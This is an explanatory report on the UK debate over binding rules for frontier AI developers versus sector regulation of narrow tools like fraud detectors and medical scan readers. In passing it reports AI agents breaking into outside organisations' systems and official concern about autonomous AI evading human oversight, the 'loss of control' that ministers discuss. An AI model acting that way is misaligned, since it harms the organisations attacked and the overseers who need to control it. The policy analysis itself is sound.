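# Regulating frontier AI but not narrow AI: the UK debate over where AI rules should apply

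## What are narrow, general-purpose and frontier AI?

Many British campaigners and parliamentarians want Parliament to set binding rules for the most powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but no new AI rules for tools that do one job, such as flagging card fraud or reading medical scans. Ministers promised a law of roughly this kind in 2024 but have not introduced it. They say existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

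Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of related tasks. Campaigners also call it specialised AI. General-purpose AI is a model that can do many different tasks, including tasks its developer did not plan for. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Two narrow tools

Radar, a fraud detector that the payments company Stripe runs for the businesses that use its service, has a fraction of a second to estimate whether an online card payment is fraudulent. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that the model combines hundreds of risk factors about the payment with data from other businesses on Stripe's network to produce a score from 0 to 99. By default, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more. Payments that score from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and go through, but on some plans a person at the business can review them.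 The business can overrule a block for future payments by adding the customer to an allow list, and it can report fraud that Radar missed, which helps improve the model.

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) includes a fraud model with 14 inputs, among them the seconds since the customer's last payment, total spending over the past 24 hours, the age of the account and whether the card was physically present. A user can't ask such a model about contract law because it has no input for a question.

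A fraud detector can miss a fraudulent payment or wrongly flag an honest one. The second error is hard to avoid because fraud is rare. If 200 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches all 200 but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest payments will also hold up 196 honest customers. People set the cut-off for flagging payments, and their choice is therefore as much a business decision as a technical one.

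People are also involved after the model has run. On Visa's card network, the model scores a payment in about a millisecond and the score goes to the cardholder's bank, which approves the payment, declines it or follows it up with the customer. Banks and card networks commonly send high-scoring payments to a fraud analyst, along with a random selection of others so that analysts can spot kinds of fraud that are new to the model (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025, *FIA Framework*). The analysts' findings then become new rules or new training data.

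A tool that reads medical scans works in a similar way. Its developer trains a model on past images that specialists have labelled, such as chest X-rays with and without signs of cancer. A hospital feeds in a new image, and the tool returns a suspected finding, often as a marked area or a score. A clinician reviews the image and the output, then decides whether to order another test, begin treatment or do nothing. Iqbal Mohamed MP told the Commons in December 2025, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, that such systems in the NHS can analyse scans in seconds and help clinicians spot serious conditions earlier and more accurately. He gave no trial results, and accuracy will differ between products.

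The developer of either tool can state in advance what it is for and what would count as a mistake. Each tool also has an obvious regulator, and financial and medical-device law already covers both.

### General-purpose and frontier models

A developer trains a general-purpose model on a very large amount of data without limiting it to a single task, and users then set the task through their instructions. The same model can write a computer program, answer a question about a drug's side effects and operate software on someone's behalf. Policy documents often call the underlying technology a "foundation model". The glossary in the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) defines a foundation model as a machine learning model, trained on very large amounts of data, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

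Card fraud offers a direct comparison. Shuster and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, instructions and tools for investigating suspicious payments. In their worked example, a payment is made 500 miles from the cardholder's home. The model plans a check on where the customer has been shopping, then writes Python code to retrieve the past week's payments and map them. A second instance of the model examines the map and finds two clusters of purchases, one near home and one near the suspicious payment. The investigation continues until there is enough evidence for a report. In tests on two stored research datasets, rather than at a working bank, investigating 1,500 of the cases a conventional detector was least certain about improved the detector's F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed frauds and false alarms, by 8.7 to 8.8 per cent.

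Stripe's detector could not have done any of this, while GPT-5 mini could also have drafted letters. But a bank that bought the finished product would see only a fraud tool. A "narrow" product can contain a "general-purpose" model, so a regulator has to know whether a rule applies to the product or the model.

Only some general-purpose models are frontier models. OpenAI offered GPT-5 mini as a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, its leading model at the time. For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK Government defined frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Because this standard is not fixed, a model can stop being frontier when a rival releases a better one, even though it can still do everything it could before, including anything dangerous. A statute that used this wording would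 need some way to set the date for the comparison.

### Breadth and skill are separate scales

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed classifying AI systems on a grid, known as "Levels of AGI", rather than on a single scale from fraud detectors at the weak end to frontier models at the strong end. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The grid separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Above the lowest levels, the researchers compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's written English only with that of people who can write English.

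| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online platforms that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
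| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system at Level 5, the top of the performance scale. Narrow systems can therefore be highly capable. A high level does not imply danger, since the chess program Stockfish has the same classification. Morris and colleagues call a general system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence, which remains hypothetical. Legal drafts use their own definitions of superintelligence.

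The scales for performance and generality are separate but not fully independent, because how general a system is depends on the standard of performance required. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, so Morris and colleagues also listed them in the narrow column at Level 2, for those tasks alone. They called all their placings approximate and said that firm ones would need a standard set of tests.

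On 29 January 2026 Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords without a party, used the grid by Morris and colleagues in a debate on superintelligence. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he cited AlphaFold as proof that superhuman narrow AI already exists and said that general AI was still only at Level 1. Morris and colleagues had given that rating as of September 2023, more than two years earlier, with mathematics and factual accuracy as examples of what held the models back. Mathematics has since become one of the leading models' strengths, so the Level 1 rating should not be taken as a description of AI in 2026. Lord Tarassenko expected the next generation of frontier models to reach a higher level.

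His policy conclusion does not depend on the old placement, because he drew his line between narrow and general AI. He welcomed sector-by-sector regulation for narrow AI, giving the example of the medicines regulator covering healthcare, and asked ministers to consult on regulating general systems. On this view, AlphaFold's superhuman skill is not by itself a reason to remove it from a sector regulator's remit.

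A law drawn that way would need a way to measure breadth, and the science of doing so is unfinished. In March 2026, another Google DeepMind team, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, proposed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that systems be tested on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would work out what share of a human sample the system outperforms. The result is a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which fits current models better than a single level does. But the profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, and the researchers do not think existing tests are good enough to produce reliable real ones. They also recommend testing a system together with its tools, and concede that the same model will then appear more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

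### The government's categories of February 2024

Whitehall has its own scheme. In February 2024 the Conservative government of the day published its response to a consultation on AI regulation, and in it the UK Government distinguished three types of system:

- **Highly capable general-purpose AI:** foundation models that handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day.
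- **Highly capable narrow AI:** foundation models that meet the same standard on a narrow set of tasks, normally within one field such as biology.
- **Agentic AI, or AI agents:** systems that can competently complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet, coding environments and narrow AI models.

In this list, "highly capable narrow AI" covers only part of what the campaign debate calls narrow AI. The government had in mind something like a large model trained on biological data. An ordinary fraud detector with 14 inputs is not a foundation model, so it falls outside the list, as do many scan readers.

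Agentic AI also overlaps with the other types. Shuster and colleagues turned a general-purpose model into an agent by giving it a place to run code and instructions to keep working until it finished. "Agentic" describes how a system works, not how many subjects the underlying model can handle.

The categories mattered because the government considered new duties only for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. It reasoned that these companies had the least clear legal responsibilities, while their systems presented some of the greatest potential risks. It thought narrow systems were more likely to be covered by an existing regulator. However, it said that developers of highly capable narrow systems might need new responsibilities in future, and that dangerous capabilities might require different measures.

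### Development and use

AI can be regulated when it is developed or when it is used. Development-stage rules apply to the company that trains a model, before anyone else uses it. For example, they might require the company to submit the model for safety testing before release. Use-based rules apply where an organisation puts a system to work, and that sector's regulator usually enforces them. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the January 2026 debate, said that existing regulators cover most AI systems "at the point of use" because they best understand the risks in their own sectors.

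That reasoning suits a scan reader well, because the danger depends on which patients a hospital scans and what its clinicians do with the result. The phrase "point of use" is a little imprecise, though, because these rules can also bind the manufacturer. For example, the medicines regulator can require a company to take an unsafe medical device off the market. The rules apply because of the device's medical purpose, which the developer of a scan reader knows from the start.

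The developer of a general-purpose model may have no specific use in mind. In 2024 the UK Government illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that rejects a well-qualified applicant, and an investigation finds that the tool discriminates. The company that sold the tool had built it on a foundation model that an overseas developer had trained on biased employment records. The accountancy firm would usually be liable under equality law, although it had the least chance of finding or fixing the fault. The same fault could affect every other product built on that model, in hospitals as well as recruitment, with a different regulator looking at each.

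Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a more drastic objection in the Lords in January 2026. He argued that sector-by-sector rules on use must fail against superintelligence, because people would already have lost control of the system whose use they were trying to regulate. His argument depends on a machine that does not exist. The recruitment case involves only a biased model and a long supply chain, so it is a reason to place duties on developers even if superintelligence is far off.

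Some checking already happens at the development stage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Baroness Lloyd said it had tested more than 30 models. Lord Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on legally requiring companies to give AISI access to their models. Such a law would have to identify the models it covers before they have users. One measure available that early is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

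## What has the UK government promised, and what is its policy now?

As of early December 2026, no UK law places duties on companies because they have developed a frontier model. The Conservative government argued for such duties in February 2024, and Labour promised them at that year's election. The UK instead has use-based regulation, voluntary testing of frontier models by AISI, and a cyber security bill that ministers may extend to cover some AI risks.

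### The Conservative case for binding duties

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, a formal statement of its plans, on AI regulation. It proposed to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new one for AI, and gave them five principles to follow. These principles, which had no statutory force, were safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. Each regulator would interpret and apply them within its own remit, so the medicines regulator and the financial regulator could reach different views of what fairness required. A new central team in government would help regulators act consistently and deal with any gaps between them.

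In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the UK Government kept this scheme. It asked several regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024 and set aside £10 million to improve regulators' technical skills. It also argued for binding requirements on the small number of organisations developing highly capable general-purpose AI, so that they would be accountable for making it sufficiently safe. These requirements were meant to work alongside the rules for how people used AI, which sector regulators would continue to make. This combination is close to what campaigners now call for.

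However, the government set no date. It expected every country to need some mandatory measures eventually, but feared that if it acted before it understood the risks, the UK would miss some of the technology's benefits and be unable to adapt. It promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", which left the decision entirely to ministers. In the meantime, it relied on a commitment leading developers made at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to share their most powerful models with governments for testing.

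Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state responsible for AI, wrote in her foreword that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the UK's approach. That is only weak evidence that they would have supported binding duties, because the approach did not yet impose any on them.

### Labour's promise and the missing bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour went beyond the Conservatives' "case for" legislation and promised binding regulation on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but in the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the new government more cautiously said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It did not list an AI bill for that session.

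The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and the government has acted on that promise. In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he had been the minister who banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. So Labour has legislated against one harmful use of AI but has not yet fulfilled its promise about developers.

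Ministers also planned to consult on AI regulation, but the consultation was repeatedly delayed. In a debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden asked when the government would launch it. Baroness Lloyd, again replying for the government, gave no date.

By then another King's Speech, in May 2026, had gone by without an AI bill. But ministers announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to set up "sandboxes" across the economy. These are controlled trials in which businesses can test new products under adjusted rules. Lloyd explained that some statutes assume a vehicle always has a human in it or a vessel always has a crew, and that these may need to change before companies can test AI versions. Lord Clement-Jones was worried about what would follow a successful trial. He said that, under the plans in the speech's briefing notes, ministers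 could permanently disapply the relevant law. Peers could not check how far the power would go because the bill's text was not yet available.

Clement-Jones called the 2024 pledge on developers "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who supports the campaign group ControlAI, asked his own front bench why it had replaced the pledge with what he considered a weaker approach.

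### Why ministers prefer to regulate use

Lloyd gave the government's clearest recent defence of its policy in the June debate, secured by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who wants a cross-sector law. Lloyd said the government still wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use because AI has so many applications.

Lloyd's main reason, which she had also given in January, was that regulators best understand the risks in their own sectors. She added that they know the market, including whether a rule would protect established companies from new competitors. Regulators also have different statutory objectives. Energy policy, for example, has to take account of decarbonisation as well as consumer protection, and Lloyd thought each regulator could best work out how its own objectives applied to AI.

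She also rejected the idea that AI is unregulated. The Online Safety Act and data protection law already apply to some AI systems, sometimes across sectors. She argued that a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing bodies and creating uncertainty.

In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators, including the Legal Services Board, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. The Conservatives had used much the same method two years earlier. A letter can get a regulator to set priorities, but it cannot grant powers that Parliament has not. Lloyd's example of progress was a tool that the medicines regulator is developing to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients. The tool should help the regulator assess proposed medicines, but it is weaker evidence of how well the regulator can supervise other people's AI.

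Lloyd's argument from expertise suits narrow tools, but it does not explain why ministers gave up on separate duties for a few frontier developers. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, asked her why the government had changed course. He described the original commitment as one to legislate across sectors, although the manifesto had promised something much narrower. Lloyd answered that broader question by explaining why she preferred sector regulators to a common approach. The February 2024 plan had included both sector regulators and duties on developers. Lloyd referred to "most" AI systems, which leaves room for an exception, but she did not say whether frontier models were one.

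Some peers opposed new rules for other reasons. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, feared that they would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments, and that Britain would lose ground to other countries. He also thought that AI companies had a commercial incentive to take safety seriously, citing Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Watson drew the opposite conclusion from Mythos. He said that Anthropic had decided against a public release because the model was dangerous, but that a company more interested in profit might decide differently, and nothing in UK law would stop it. Both peers described voluntary choices by one company, which are poor evidence of what its competitors would do.

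### Areas with no regulator

Holmes asked Lloyd what would happen in "a domain with no competent regulator". He also asked how people could expect consistent treatment when they might encounter AI in health, education, tax and benefits, each with its own arrangements.

Lloyd replied that all regulation has to balance consistency against rules that suit their context, and that consistency is not always more important. She did not say who would act where no regulator existed.

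The question matters in recruitment, for example, because ordinary hiring has no dedicated regulator comparable to the one for medicines, although equality and data protection law apply to employers. Holmes had complained earlier in the debate that AI was rejecting young job applicants without their knowledge. Applicants who do not know that software made the decision are unlikely to complain to anyone. The Conservatives had recognised the general problem in 2023, when they gave their proposed central team the job of addressing gaps, but Lloyd did not mention such a team in her answer.

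This kind of gap affects narrow tools as much as frontier models, so a law that covered only frontier developers would not close it. This is one of the main reasons some peers want a cross-sector law.

### Testing by consent

AISI is the UK body that works most directly with frontier models, and it depends on cooperation. Narayan says it has more than a hundred technical experts. Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their models' safeguards because of AISI's findings, and that AISI shares what it learns with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. Voluntary testing has therefore led to changes, but the number of models AISI has tested does not show how many others it wanted to test or whether it saw each one early enough.

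*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the limits of a voluntary system. AISI, which the committee says "is not a regulator", has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release or that the developer will disclose incidents. If AISI considers a model unsafe and the company disagrees, nobody has to act on AISI's view.

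Access also depends on foreign governments. Lord Tarassenko said in June that AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration later in the year blocked testing bodies outside the US from seeing such models. By 12 October AISI had resumed its tests, including work on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law requiring access would have helped against an unwilling company, but it would have been less useful here because another country's government was blocking access.

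Tarassenko was worried about British ministers too, because AISI was a unit inside a government department and a future government could quickly close it or change its role. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot for parliamentary time. As he described it, the bill would have secured AISI's future and its testing role. Forcing a company to hand over a model would need a further power.

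### The October 2026 measures

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. His government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been in charge of AI policy, and peers asked an urgent question about what would happen to funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Burnham gave Narayan a seat in the Cabinet. He later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to do this, but said he was now extremely relieved that he had (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*).

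In August, Narayan raised the possibility of legislating if voluntary testing failed. On 12 October, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, he said at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He did not specify what would make legislation necessary.

Narayan opened with early factory laws, which he said had done little for child workers because the state could not enforce them. This began to change in 1833, he said, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four people. He concluded that expert institutions matter as well as laws. The history also supports the case for legislation, because the 1833 Act gave inspectors a legal right to enter factories, whereas AISI's scientists examine a model only if its developer agrees.

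The government published its measures the same day in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers wanted to expand the work of two government pilots that had used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in public systems. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would also work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies that governments normally plan for.

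The main legal measure was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill tightens cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations it covers will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will face tougher fines if they break the rules. In June Lloyd had described the bill as an "all-hazards" measure, meaning that organisations must manage risks to their services whatever technology those risks come from.

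Ministers said in October that they would explore changes to the bill and the wider rules around it to protect essential services from "loss of control", meaning autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine reported these as coming amendments, but the Cabinet Office said ministers still had to work through the detail with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out any new duties.

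Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, thought this amounted to very little. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she pointed out that ministers would only "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the bill and "look at" near-miss reporting. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting, which she called the most modest measure, might apply only to the victims of an incident.

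Her last point is the most important for the frontier-only approach. If an AI agent got into a hospital's network, the hospital could usefully report what happened to its own systems, but it would probably not know whether the same model had behaved similarly during testing or had got into three other networks that week. The developer might know both. A reporting duty that covered only operators of essential services would miss much of the information that could prevent the next incident.

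Businesses wanted different things from the changes. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity-checking software, wanted ministers to consider kill switches in the bill, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the focus on detecting threats and reporting incidents, but warned against heavy regulation that would make Britain less competitive.

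Narayan did say that developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This is close to the rule campaigners want, but it is not legally binding.

### The prime minister takes up the issue

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published its report. It found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. Some concern models before their release: the UK has no statutory power to obtain access to a model, too few controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and no requirement for safety evidence. Others are that developers have no general duty to report incidents and that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also wanted better protection for whistleblowers.

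The committee did not think legislation aimed at known risks would be enough by itself. It suggested adding a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. These proposals go further than the 2024 manifesto pledge, and some would apply to more than frontier AI.

Twelve days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and read from a letter he had received from AISI the day before. AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It stressed the uncertainty, but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A cyber attack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and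 nature pointed to the use of AI tools.

Burnham proposed four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that developers keep it away from people who would misuse it. In his evidence, published as a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham added that the experts might work inside the AI companies.

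Two of these principles, that developers report incidents and undergo independent checks, would address much of Polo's criticism if Parliament made them law. Burnham proposed the principles as the basis for an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit that November.

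There are good reasons to seek an international agreement. Companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. Narayan said in October that no country can isolate itself from capable models, because developers increasingly release them openly. But international agreement may be harder to get than a British statute. The United States is a G20 member, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. Seeking a compact also doesn't prevent Parliament from passing its own law in the meantime, at least for companies that offer their models in Britain.

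Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had said governments needed to intervene.

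At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He said the government would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and table an amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should also cover its own services. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention October's ideas about loss of control and near misses in its account of the bill, though ministers may not have given them up. Burnham "asked" developers to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

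Press commentators noticed a change in attitude more than in the law. The Week's round-up *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times describing AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. Tom Ough of UnHerd gave him some credit for changing his mind, but thought the delay reflected badly on him.

The main measures had the following status in early December 2026:

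| Status | Measure | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Data protection, online safety, equality and sector-specific law | Organisations that supply or use AI, where each law applies |
| Law | Ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent | Anyone creating the images |
| Voluntary | AISI's testing of frontier models | Nobody; developers choose to take part |
| Voluntary | Requests to be transparent and to hold back systems that companies cannot control | Nobody |
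| Bill before Parliament | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers |
| Amendment promised | Review of whether that bill's rules should cover government services | Ministers |
| Under consideration | Protection against loss of control; reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Not yet decided |
| International proposal | Manchester Compact | Depends on what G20 members agree |
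| Promised in 2024, no bill | Binding regulation of companies developing the most powerful models | Nobody at present |

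## What rules already cover fraud detection and medical scan reading?

Anyone who sells a scan reader or runs a fraud detector in Britain has to obey older laws that carry penalties, although critics often describe British AI policy as voluntary. In Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap*, Jane Smith of the software company ThoughtSpot argues that companies have little incentive to follow the government's AI principles without legal duties or sanctions behind them. Her criticism of the principles is fair, but it doesn't apply to the older laws.

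Before selling a tool that reads medical scans, a manufacturer has to assess it against safety requirements, and often needs an outside body to check that assessment. A bank, by contrast, doesn't need a regulator's approval before it starts using a fraud detection tool.

### Getting a scan reader on to the market

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. According to the trade body techUK, the MHRA stressed at a briefing for developers that the manufacturer's statement of intended purpose determines whether software is a medical device, its risk class and what evidence it needs.

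A tool that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays is a medical device. Under MHRA guidance described in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, software that only transcribes a consultation or drafts a letter for a clinician to review does not count as one.

Medical devices fall into four risk classes. *Determining if a technology is a medical device*, from the NHS-hosted AI and Digital Regulations Service, describes Class I as generally low risk, Classes IIa and IIb as medium and Class III as high. For most Class I products, the manufacturer declares that it has met the rules and registers the device with the MHRA. For Class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an independent assessor, known in the UK as an approved body.

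The British classification rules come from a 1993 EU directive, which left software in Class I unless a specific rule moved it up. Software that allows direct diagnosis belongs in Class IIa or above, so a tool that detects cancer should get an outside check. But a manufacturer may be able to argue for Class I by describing its product more modestly, for example as an aid to sorting a radiologist's worklist.

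In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported a year later. According to HTN, the Commission found that manufacturers had self-declared many AI products as Class I, which left regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. The Commission thought some of these products might need more than self-registration.

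Whatever a device's class, its manufacturer must keep technical documents showing that it is safe and performs as claimed, including an evaluation of the clinical evidence. The regulations set no minimum accuracy for a scan reader. They also contain few provisions aimed specifically at software, as the MHRA acknowledged in a 2021 consultation, *Chapter 10 Software as a Medical Device*.

Manufacturers can also sell to British hospitals using a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Great Britain will accept these marks until 2028 or 2030, depending on the device, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the MHRA has consulted on accepting them indefinitely. The CE route could mean a stricter check for software, because the EU's newer device rules put most diagnostic software in Class IIa or higher.

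### Monitoring after the sale

A tool that did well in testing may do worse at a hospital with different scanners or patients, and its performance can drift over time. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to run a monitoring plan for each device on the British market. They must usually report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if a patient has died and within two if there is a serious threat to public health. Since April 2026, manufacturers have also paid an annual registration fee towards the MHRA's monitoring work, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Medical Devices (Fees Amendment) Regulations 2026 Debate* (2026).

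Incident reporting is better suited to a pump that stops working than to a scan reader that misses a tumour, because the hospital may not discover the cancer for a year and may not then connect it with the software. The Commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, and a way for the public to look up a device's safety record (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). It also proposed that new models start under close supervision and qualify for fuller authorisation later.

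The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this did not immediately change the law. Ministers had already tabled amendments to the Health Bill in September to support a future licensing regime for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

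Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, but a significant change can require a new assessment. Under draft regulations that the MHRA published in May 2026, a manufacturer could instead describe its planned changes in advance and have an approved body agree to them. If Parliament approves, the regulations are expected to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The MHRA also plans to move some software from Class I to higher risk classes, according to Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*.

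The MHRA has been using a sandbox called the AI Airlock to test how well its rules work for AI. Regulators work with developers on real products to find out where the rules are unclear or unsuitable, but the Airlock does not approve products for sale. Baroness Lloyd cited it as an example of regulators "already acting" on AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven case studies from the second phase, which began in April 2025. The lessons included a need for clear guidance on pre-agreed changes and on intended purpose, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The programme is funded at £1.2 million a year until 2029.

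### Who answers for a missed cancer?

If an AI scan reader and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient will probably claim against the hospital. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, thinks claims against the treating organisation are far more likely than claims against the developer. Its schemes cover NHS care that involves AI. It tells clinicians to check an AI result before acting on it, as they would any other test result.

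A court deciding whether a clinician was negligent would ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported their actions, and whether that opinion was logical. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, applied existing principles like this one to AI in a statement of July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), clinicians who do not understand an AI tool, or do not oversee it properly, risk a finding of negligence. A radiologist might also risk one by refusing, without a logical reason, to use a tool that is good at finding tumours.

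The outcome is less clear if a radiologist reasonably relies on an output that turns out to be wrong. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that the clinician was not negligent and the claim should fail. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights a part of the statement that is more helpful to patients, under which an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The courts have not yet settled how the standard of care applies to AI.

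The patient could also try to claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But the Act was written for physical goods. Clyde & Co thinks it may cover a scanner with built-in AI, but it applies less clearly to software supplied separately. Two patients harmed by the same algorithm could therefore have different rights if one hospital bought it inside a machine and the other downloaded it.

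SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce concluded English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Medical Protection, which represents doctors and so has an interest in the answer, warns in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) that clinicians could end up carrying all the legal responsibility. Both could be right. Someone may usually be liable under existing law, but a developer has less reason to fix a fault if the NHS usually pays.

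The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has provisionally proposed treating software and AI systems as products regardless of how a company supplies them. Its consultation, *Product liability*, runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to make final recommendations late that year, and any change in the law would come after that.

### When software blocks a payment

The law on fraud detectors deals mainly with how an organisation uses people's data, treats its customers and manages its own risks. It has no equivalent of the approved body.

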